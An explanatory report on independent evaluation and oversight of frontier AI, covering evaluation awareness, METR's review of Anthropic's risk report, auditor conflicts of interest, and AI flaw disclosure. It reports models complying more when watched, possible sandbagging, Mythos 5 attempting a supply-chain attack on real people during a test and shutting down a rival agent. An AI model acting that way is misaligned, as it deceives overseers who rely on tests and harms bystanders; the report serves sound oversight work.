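The size of the effect also varies a lot between models. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside some value, such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when a cue suggested they were being monitored. The gap, averaged over 32 values, ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across the models. Most of these models are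 well behind the current frontier, and following a rule about sympathy is very different from sabotage, but the range makes it hard to justify using one correction factor for every model.

A model's answers may depend on who is asking. Transluce found that Claude becomes less confident when it recognizes the user as an alignment researcher, according to *面对对齐研究者，Claude会心虚* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. Alignment researchers do much of the outside evaluation of models, so this effect could give them an unrepresentative picture of how Claude answers other people. The finding concerns only confidence and doesn't show that Claude hides dangerous behavior from researchers. Evaluators could check for such an effect by asking the same questions under several identities, including some that don't hint at their profession.

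Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging shows how hard results can be to interpret. According to OpenAI, Apollo indicated to the model that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or train the ability out of it. GPT-5.5 still got perfect or nearly perfect scores, so there was little sign that it was underperforming. But 52% of the samples contained at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment evaluation, compared with none in the comparison condition. The scores could mean that the model had no inclination to sandbag, or that it realized Apollo was looking for sandbagging.

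Bad behavior is easier to interpret. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

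That recommendation seems right, and it implies that when a model recognizes a test, bad behavior is more informative than good behavior. Good behavior may only be a reaction to the test, but if the model behaves badly because it believes that nothing is real, then a mistaken belief is enough to make it dangerous.

More realistic tests would help, but OpenAI points out that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look plainly artificial to the next. Developers can also compare test results with how models behave in real use, as OpenAI did. Most outside evaluators can't do this without the developer's data.

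### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic faced all these problems in its August 2026 risk report. The section on misalignment in high-stakes settings concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm was low for the models the company had on July 15. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese trade press article, reports that this was one level higher than February's "very low". Behavior in deliberately extreme tests contributed to the change. In one test, several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

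Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims, most of which concern what the models can do, what they are inclined to do, and what would happen if they tried:

- On ability, Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". ITmedia explains these as abilities that a model does not show in ordinary benchmarks but might use in particular situations.
- On inclination, Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It considers severe misalignment that pervades a model's behavior and has escaped notice very unlikely, and expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.
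- On safeguards, it thinks they would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. For unknown, pervasive misalignment, it says only that this is "somewhat likely".

The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

Because Anthropic has only modest confidence in its safeguards against unknown, pervasive misalignment, much depends on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on earlier models, on experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, on how it trained the current models, and on its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose two checks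 would each miss a misaligned model one time in five. If they miss it for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in 25. If both miss it because the model recognizes tests, the figure stays at one in five.

Anthropic acknowledges this danger in the limitations of its case, which say that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that the models may have stronger covert capabilities. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers the combination of test awareness and deception especially worrying, because a model could lower its performance to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. The company is working on more realistic tests but says its measures of awareness are imperfect.

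In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report, working only from Anthropic's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They call their review relatively lightweight, and they did not have the embedded access that Anthropic announced the same month. For its March review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR had received other materials as well as an unredacted report. Reviewers who see only a report can test its reasoning and notice evidence that doesn't fit, but they can't discover a failed test that the company left out.

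Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during publication. That is reassuring about this review, but a right of veto could still make reviewers more cautious in what they write.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but withheld from the public one also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public report would therefore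 have trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic and its reviewers thus agreed on the rating but disagreed about how much of Anthropic's argument supported it. This disagreement affects how long the rating can last. If risk is low because a company knows how to train well-behaved models, its next model may be safe for the same reason, but the argument that current models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe weakens with every improvement in capability.

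Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence insufficient to confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models. Their review therefore neither shows that the models are misaligned nor independently confirms that the alignment training works.

METR had much more access when it assessed the same risk report's section on automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was part of its longer assessment at Anthropic. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because the two reviews address different questions, comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access changed METR's view. An early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives, so a low rating for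 catastrophic risk doesn't settle whether Anthropic should already have been acting on the warning.

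## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator can reach a sound conclusion about risk and still have reasons to soften it. In most outside assessments of AI so far, the developer chose the evaluator and was free not to invite it back. Funding generally comes from a mix of philanthropy and payments by the developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may come to favor the client, consciously or not.

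### When leniency pays

A lenient report makes it more likely that the client will hire the auditor again, but it also carries a risk of exposure. Let *V* be the value of the client's future fees, *d* the amount by which leniency raises the chance of keeping the client, *q* the chance that someone exposes the leniency, and *L* the auditor's loss if that happens. Leniency pays when

*d* × *V* > *q* × *L*

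Suppose that being rehired by a client is worth $5 million in future profit to an auditor, and that the chance of being rehired is 50% after a critical report and 90% after a lenient one. Leniency then raises the auditor's expected profit by 40% of $5 million, or $2 million. If exposure would cost the auditor $10 million in business from other clients, leniency is profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. At 5%, the expected loss is $500,000, and the auditor comes out $1.5 million ahead.

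Paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't solve this problem, because the auditor still wants to be hired again next year. The chance that a poor audit is exposed may also be low in AI. A weak safeguard can go unnoticed for years if nobody attacks it, and when a company redacts the evidence, outsiders can't check the auditor's reasoning.

An auditor with few clients has more to lose from offending one of them. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI auditors might find this limit hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers. For example, an auditor with four equal clients and no other income would get 25% of its fees from each.

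Other work could reduce an evaluator's dependence on a client's fees, but selling that client advice increases it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Andersen stood to lose those fees as well as its audit fee, and it ignored signs of fraud when they appeared.

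Letting the client choose the auditor causes a further problem, even if no auditor changes its opinion to win business. Suppose there are five auditors, and each has a 20% chance of honestly holding a lenient view of some product. There is a 67% chance that at least one does. A company that can ask all five for their views before hiring one will usually find a lenient auditor, and the public will see only that auditor's report.

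In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Bonds at least had a common rating scale, and a rating that was too generous came to light when the borrower stopped paying. An overly generous judgment about a rare AI catastrophe might never come to light, or might do so only when it was too late.

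### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct evidence that incentives change what auditors report comes from a two-year field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit from an outside firm, which the factory hired and paid. The auditor measured pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution control board.

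The board could fine a plant, cut off its water and electricity, or close it. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to almost 10% of plants for some time. But the board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable.

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* explains how the researchers divided 473 plants at random between the existing system and a new one:

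| | Existing system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | Random assignment |
| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees from a common pool |
| Checks on the auditor | None | Engineers re-measured a random 20% of readings, without notice |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Incentive payments in the second year |

The researchers sent technical staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat the measurements with the same technology and learn the true pollution levels. These "backchecks" covered six water and three air pollutants. They took place at a random subset of plants soon after the auditors' visits, and at all plants a year after the new system began. The gap between the two readings showed how truthful each auditor had been, which researchers can rarely observe.

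Under the existing system, 29% of audit reports falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. For particulate matter, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but 59% did. They put nearly three quarters of plants just below the limit, but the backchecks found only 19% in that range. Many auditors probably never ran all the tests, because a full audit cost about 40,000 rupees and the average fee was far lower.

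Under the new system, the share of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors. Reports under the new system still clustered slightly below the limit, so the reform did not remove all of the bias.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings, and water pollution fell by more. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

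### What carries over to AI

Many of Gujarat's auditors misreported when the plant chose and paid them, even though they had instruments and a numerical limit. An AI evaluator works with vaguer standards and could favor a client without falsifying anything, for example by choosing an easier test or calling a worrying result inconclusive. J-PAL, a research network that Duflo co-founded, thinks similar reforms would probably work in other audit markets because nearly all have the same conflict of interest.

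However, the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source and size of the fee, and the checks together, so the results don't show what pooled payment would achieve alone. In the calculation above, random assignment removes the gain from pleasing a client, and backchecks raise the chance of exposure. The higher fee made a full audit affordable. An auditor on a fixed fee from a pool can still save money by doing less work, so a pool without backchecks might produce unbiased but careless reports.

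Backchecks are harder in AI. A second evaluator can rerun a set of tasks on the same version of a model, or regrade a sample of transcripts, and this would catch made-up or sloppy results. But the evaluator can't check a judgment that the risk of catastrophe is "low" by repeating a measurement.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to spread among them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialized nonprofits and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time employees in total. If only three organizations can do a particular assessment and two have ties to the developer, only one independent evaluator is left, so it can't be chosen at random.

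The law also helped in Gujarat, where plants had to undergo an audit and cleaned up because the board could punish them. A developer that takes part voluntarily could turn away an evaluator it didn't choose. Even if it let the evaluator in, it would have less reason than a Gujarat plant to act on a bad report.

### Remedies and their costs

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, even $10 million would pay for at least 16 audits at the lowest assurance level, so money is not the main obstacle for companies of this size.

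Control of the fund is a bigger difficulty. Competitors that pool resources can run into antitrust law, so Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Pooling stops one company from rewarding its own evaluator, but the companies may still share an interest in lenient evaluators. If contributions are voluntary, they can also threaten to stop paying. A compulsory levy or government funding would remove that threat, though government funding would expose evaluators to changes in political priorities.

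Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by insurers or by business customers in high-stakes sectors. In January they called for urgent research and wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, but recommended no particular payment model because there was so little evidence.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June with proposals mainly for the US federal government, endorses either government or pooled funding for evaluators. It warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning. Agencies could then randomly assign highly rated evaluators to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

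This is a notable position for a company that would lose some control over its evaluators. But under the proposal, agencies "could" assign evaluators at random and wouldn't have to. Each developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, so the developer would still choose unless an agency stepped in.

Assignment by a neutral body also has drawbacks. The draw could send a specialist in biological weapons to a company whose main problem is cybersecurity, unless the body first matches evaluators to the work. New evaluators need time to learn a company's systems, which is also a drawback of the regular rotation that Koivula and Tlaie recommend. Companies would have a strong incentive to lobby whoever makes the assignments. For high-stakes judgments these drawbacks seem worth accepting, since letting companies shop for an evaluator can defeat the purpose of the assessment.

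Disclosing financial ties is cheaper and can start at once. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that publishing an audit's terms may improve the quality of audits paid for by the client. But a reader who learns that an evaluator gets 30% of its income from a developer still has to guess how far to discount the report. If every qualified evaluator has similar ties, the reader also can't turn to a more independent one.

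Some ties, such as shareholdings, need stronger rules. Many experts hold shares in AI companies where they once worked, and they may not be able to sell quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They leave open how to treat index funds, which may include AI companies.

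Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. They reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they also keep scarce experts out of work they do well. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. A lead auditor could abuse this by signing off on work that a conflicted subcontractor controlled. To discourage this, Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings personally, a rule that improved results in financial auditing.

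Evaluators also need protection when they report something unwelcome. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. Open retaliation, such as a lawsuit, is easy to recognize, but it is much harder to prove that a company declined to renew a contract because of a critical report, since the company can give another reason. Fixed terms of several years would help, although a company could then be stuck with an incompetent evaluator.

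### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have adopted some of these safeguards themselves. Eight organizations, including METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets out conditions for an independent evaluation. SecureBio helped to write the standard and explains how it meets each part:

| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's stated practice |
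|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests a version close to the one customers will get, and asks for one without safety filters or safety training. Tells the public if access was insufficient. |
| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts money that depends on the results. Discloses funding, or the lack of it, in every public report. |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its methods and controls the analysis and text of its public reports. Developers see the reports in advance to identify confidential business information. |
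| Methods and results | Reports the tests, settings, results, model versions and period of access. |
| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous or proprietary details and says whether this affects the conclusions. Developers can't redact a result because it is unfavorable. |

SecureBio also guards against developers that try to influence the score directly rather than through the evaluator. It keeps some test items entirely private and compares the model's performance on them with its performance on the shared items. A model that does much better on the shared items may have been trained on them. Developers receive only summary statistics, so they can't tell which tasks to train for.

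AEF-1 deals well with crude conflicts of interest, such as a bonus for a favorable result. It does little about an evaluator's interest in future fees, because it lets SecureBio accept money from a developer that can choose someone else next time. That may be realistic for a young field with little other funding, but the evaluators wrote these rules for themselves, and SecureBio reports on its own compliance. SecureBio also still needs Anthropic's permission to publish its current review, even though it controls the text.

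### Shared funders and staff

Some critics doubt that evaluators are independent even when no developer pays them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the funding and staff careers behind the Forum's twelve members. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good and is now a major funder of work on AI catastrophe.

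One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding advisor at Transluce. Another is Page Hedley, who heads the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist charity.

Bak-Coleman applies the test in METR's own conflict policy of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies, and doubts that a nonprofit in the middle would reassure anyone.

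He anticipates the replies that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares or changed their views. He answers that he objects to the structure, whatever the intentions of the people in it, and that public trust depends partly on appearances. This is a fair answer about legitimacy, but whether someone still owns shares matters a great deal for bias, because a person who has sold them no longer loses money when the company does badly.

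Miles Brundage had already defended a similar tie at AVERI, the auditing institute he leads. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, including donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may be right, and employees are well placed to see their company's faults, but any who own shares in it would also lose money from a damaging audit.

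The shortage of experts partly excuses the movement of staff, though the resulting ties can still cause harm. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do it at a frontier company, so a strict ban on former employees would leave few qualified evaluators.

Bak-Coleman's map shows connections, but not whether any of them changed a finding. He says that it is not exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to build it. The ties also don't all push evaluators in the same direction. A donor with a stake in an AI company might prefer reassuring reports, while one who fears human extinction might prefer alarming ones. METR bluntly criticized Anthropic's evidence on misalignment, which doesn't look like an attempt to protect the company.

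Shared funding may have more influence on which questions evaluators ask. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments using non-public information concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. These risks are serious, and funders' priorities are only one possible reason for the focus, but problems such as emotional dependence on chatbots may get less attention as a result. Agreement among evaluators who share the same assumptions is also weaker confirmation than it seems. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that no evaluator should depend on a single funder or have AI companies on its board. The first rule would help only if the funders had different priorities.

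*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators' incentives sometimes lead them to side with AI companies against regulation. It also argues that evaluations are useful only if the law requires them and forces companies to act on the results, and that no such law exists. A commenter on the essay replied that regulations do exist and that evaluators' work often helped to get them passed. Illinois now requires annual audits of the largest developers, so the claim that no such law exists is at least partly out of date. The claim about incentives could still be right, since evaluators that rely on companies for voluntary access have a reason not to antagonize them over legislation.

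### The pressure to stay welcome

An evaluator with pooled funding, no shares and no former colleagues at the company would still need the company to grant it access. Access brings early knowledge of unreleased models, research that nobody else can publish, and a chance to influence the company's safeguards. If the evaluator values future access as highly as the $5 million in future fees in the calculation at the start, it is just as tempted to be lenient.

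Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind new laws on AI evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and doesn't name the evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, describe the same pressure. They write that because developers take part voluntarily, evaluators may avoid findings or disclosures that could lose them access to future models.

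Public funding does not remove this dependence. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues, yet Anthropic was able to keep Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's pre-release testing. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, the institute could not require the company to submit the model.

Evaluators sometimes criticize the companies that give them access. Apollo complained publicly about OpenAI's limits less than three weeks after OpenAI announced their agreement. An evaluator that stays silent also risks its reputation, which may be its most valuable asset. But outsiders see only the criticisms that evaluators make public, so they can't tell from a few frank reports how often others held back.

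A legal right of access would address this pressure more directly than a change in funding. Under Anthropic's proposals, the evaluator would receive an unredacted risk report, the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. It could publish its concerns about the company, subject to confidentiality rules. If the evaluator did not get enough time or access, a government agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models.

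A legal right of access would fully protect evaluators only if the developer didn't also choose among them. Otherwise the right would cover only the evaluator the developer picked, and the developer could still replace a critical evaluator with a milder one. Requiring assessments by law may also make companies less cooperative. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

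## How outsiders find and report flaws

Evaluators need a developer's consent to see a model's internals, but anyone with an account can test a released product. Researchers, journalists and ordinary users find flaws this way without a contract or an invitation. They then have to decide whom to tell and how long to wait before making the flaw public.

### The custom in software security

Suppose a researcher discovers that a banking app lets customers read each other's statements. If she publishes at once, she warns customers but also shows thieves the method before the bank can act. If she tells only the bank, it may delay the fix, and customers won't know they are exposed. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which she tells the bank first and publishes after an agreed time, usually 90 days.

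Security specialists have spent three decades developing ways for outsiders to find and report flaws, as Longpre, Zhu and colleagues describe in *FLARE-AI* (2026). When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help them respond together. A public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each vulnerability a number so that everyone can refer to the same one. Many companies publish rules on what outsiders may test, and some pay rewards for valid reports ("bug bounties").

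AI companies have adopted part of this system. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 40% ran bounties, about 16% accepted reports under published rules without paying, and 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Among companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI-specific problems and only 8% had no channel. OpenAI (2025) also has a policy of assigning CVE numbers to technical security vulnerabilities that outsiders report in its products.

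### What is different about AI

Suppose a chatbot, when asked in Swahili for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, gives double the correct figure in 18% of its answers. An engineer who tries the question five times has a 37% chance of seeing only correct answers, and may reject a report of the flaw as impossible to reproduce. OpenAI's bounty for safety flaws, for example, accepts attacks that hijack a user's AI agent only if they work at least half the time. Such a rule keeps engineers from spending time on flukes, but it would be much too strict for dosage advice, because about 1,800 of every 10,000 people who asked this question would get a wrong answer.

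It is also hard to say when such a flaw is fixed. The bank's engineers can correct the faulty code and check that the app no longer shows other people's statements. A chatbot's developer can retrain the model, change its instructions or add a filter, but each may only make the error rarer. Even if the repaired chatbot answers 200 test questions correctly, its error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (the 95% upper confidence bound). The finder and the developer therefore have to agree on what error rate counts as fixed. Some flaws may never meet a strict target. Piao and colleagues quote Google's view that fully preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, "may be completely infeasible".

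Some attacks work on many models, so one flaw may affect several developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so whoever finds a flaw has to contact each company separately. The forms in the 12 reporting systems they surveyed had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that some of these channels existed.

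Finally, many harmful answers involve no break-in or stolen data, so companies don't treat them as security bugs. Piao and colleagues counted how often company policies explicitly accepted or excluded each type of problem:

| Problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extracting a proprietary model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 |
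| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The wrong dosage would probably count as a hallucination, which most of these policies exclude. Companies often explained exclusions by saying that a problem had no demonstrable security impact or was expected behavior. A security team may be the wrong group to correct medical advice. But Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents and found that most concerned unsafe content. Many companies thus invite reports about the problems their security teams know how to handle rather than the ones the public more often reads about.

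### A standard report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues, proposes a standard flaw report, disclosure programs that legally protect researchers, and a center that passes each report to every affected developer. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, implements much of the first proposal and some of the third.

FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts. Those who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. A report that names only "Claude", for instance, could refer to any of several models, in various modes, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. The form therefore requires only about six fields and offers up to 30, depending on earlier answers. Its first questions are whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw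 maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.

A report on the invented dosage flaw, based on FLARE-AI's fields, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | A pharmacist in Mombasa, with an email address for questions |
| System | Example Assistant 3, standard mode, mobile app, used in Kenya |
| Date found | November 9, 2026 |
| Has harm already occurred? | No known case |
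| Could someone exploit it maliciously? | Unlikely |
| Child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Description | Asked in Swahili for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, the assistant sometimes gives twice the figure on the package leaflet |
| Expected behavior | The leaflet's figure in every language |
| Frequency | 36 wrong answers out of 200 in Swahili, 1 out of 200 in English |
| Steps to reproduce | Ask each of the 200 attached questions once, in a new conversation |
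| Possible harm | Accidental overdose |
| Severity | High for a person who follows the advice, moderate for society |
| People affected | Swahili speakers, especially those who can't easily ask a pharmacist |
| Possible policy violation | The developer's promise of accurate health information |
| Evidence | All 400 answers and a photograph of the leaflet |
| Other systems | Two rival assistants make the same error less often |
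| Publication plan | Warn local pharmacists now and publish in full after 30 days |
| Recipients | All three developers and a public database of AI flaws |

The comparison with English helps the developer find the cause, since it suggests that the model has the right figure but often fails to give it in Swahili. The counts matter even more, because they show that an engineer who sees five correct answers has no reason to dismiss the report. If the 200 questions are typical, the true error rate in Swahili is probably between 13% and 24%. After a repair, the developer can ask the same questions again, and add new ones in case the repair works only on the pharmacist's. If 2% of the answers are still wrong, the developer and the pharmacist can discuss whether that rate is acceptable.

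Someone may have to settle disputes over reported flaws. At DEF CON 32, a hacker convention, organizers gave participants documents describing each model's purpose and scope. Participants then submitted statistical evidence of flaws, and an independent panel handled disputes. Longpre and colleagues consider this proof that the approach is feasible at scale. However, disputes are easier to settle at an event with agreed rules than with a company that never asked for the report.

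If the flaw had already led someone to take an overdose, that would be an incident, and the developer might have to report it separately to the authorities.

### Passing reports to every developer

The proposed center would work somewhat like a mailing list. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests tagging each report and letting organizations subscribe to tags. Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its own models, and a government agency to every report about cybersecurity. A health ministry might want every report about medical advice in its country's languages.

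FLARE-AI lets the reporter choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, then sends each one the same machine-readable report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design, and several participating organizations have committed to connecting their systems to the tool. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports on its own servers, so there is no central collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. But a body such as CERT still has to follow up on fixes and settle on a common publication date.

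Choosing a publication date can be difficult when a flaw affects several developers. If two developers repair it in a month and a third needs six months, early publication endangers the third company's users, while a long delay leaves everyone else uninformed. A center could publish a general warning first and withhold the details until the third developer has finished. It would also need a final deadline so that the slowest company couldn't delay the details indefinitely.

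As of mid-2026, Longpre and colleagues considered AI flaw reporting decades behind software flaw reporting. They had tried early versions of FLARE-AI with security researchers but had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster responses. Machine-readable reports may also favor large companies that can afford to connect their systems to FLARE-AI.

### How long to wait

A waiting period before publication makes sense if the developer can use it to repair the flaw and attackers would benefit from early publication. Neither condition always holds for AI flaws. The evaluation group Transluce therefore separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, adopted in August 2026. The first category covers conventional vulnerabilities and the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the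 developer about these first, and waits no more than 60 days before publishing unless both sides agree to extend the period. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

For behavioral flaws, such as manipulation or bad responses to people in a mental health crisis, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether publicity would help people choose safer products. This approach seems right for the dosage error, because a quick warning could prevent an overdose and would give attackers little to use. The pharmacist has good reason to warn colleagues at once and to give the developer a few weeks before publishing the full data.

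Transluce may also withhold advance notice from companies that offer researchers no legal protection or have a pattern of retaliating against them. This gives companies a reason to protect researchers, but users could be harmed by a dangerous flaw that the company could have fixed with advance notice.

### Legal risks for researchers

The pharmacist takes little legal risk, because asking about painkillers is ordinary use. Researchers who try to make a model produce forbidden content take more risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this work. The terms exist to deter misuse, but companies could also use them against people who test in good faith.

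The most likely penalty is losing an account. Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the 2024 proposal, helped show that the image generator Midjourney had what he and Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation, and suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a user hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues also knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspended accounts during public interest research. A ban can also end a researcher's other projects that depend on the same model.

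Lawsuits are a rarer threat, but they could cost a researcher far more. In the United States, companies could try to use two laws:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over access to a computer without authorization, or beyond what the authorization permits. A developer could argue that a jailbreak exceeds the permission given to ordinary users, although how the law applies to attacks on AI models is complicated.
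- Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

Some violations of either law are also crimes. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people for good-faith security research, but it doesn't stop companies from suing. The policy also covers only security research. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the workshop described by Stanford HAI that the law should explicitly protect research on other problems, such as bias and toxic output.

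A company might argue that outside research into its model amounts to hacking. OpenAI alleged this about The New York Times's research when it sought to have the newspaper's copyright lawsuit dismissed. Both are large organizations with lawyers, but a graduate student who read about the dispute might well choose a safer topic.

Longpre and colleagues likewise warn that researchers might choose milder problems to study, or share findings only with close contacts. Their observations come from informal discussions among people who already did this work, so they can't show how common such caution is and leave out anyone who was too worried to begin.

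### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under one of them, the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorized under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

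Under the technical safe harbor, companies would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. They would set up independent review of access requests and a transparent appeals process, and reinstate anyone they had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would test only the systems covered, report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep details confidential for the agreed period.

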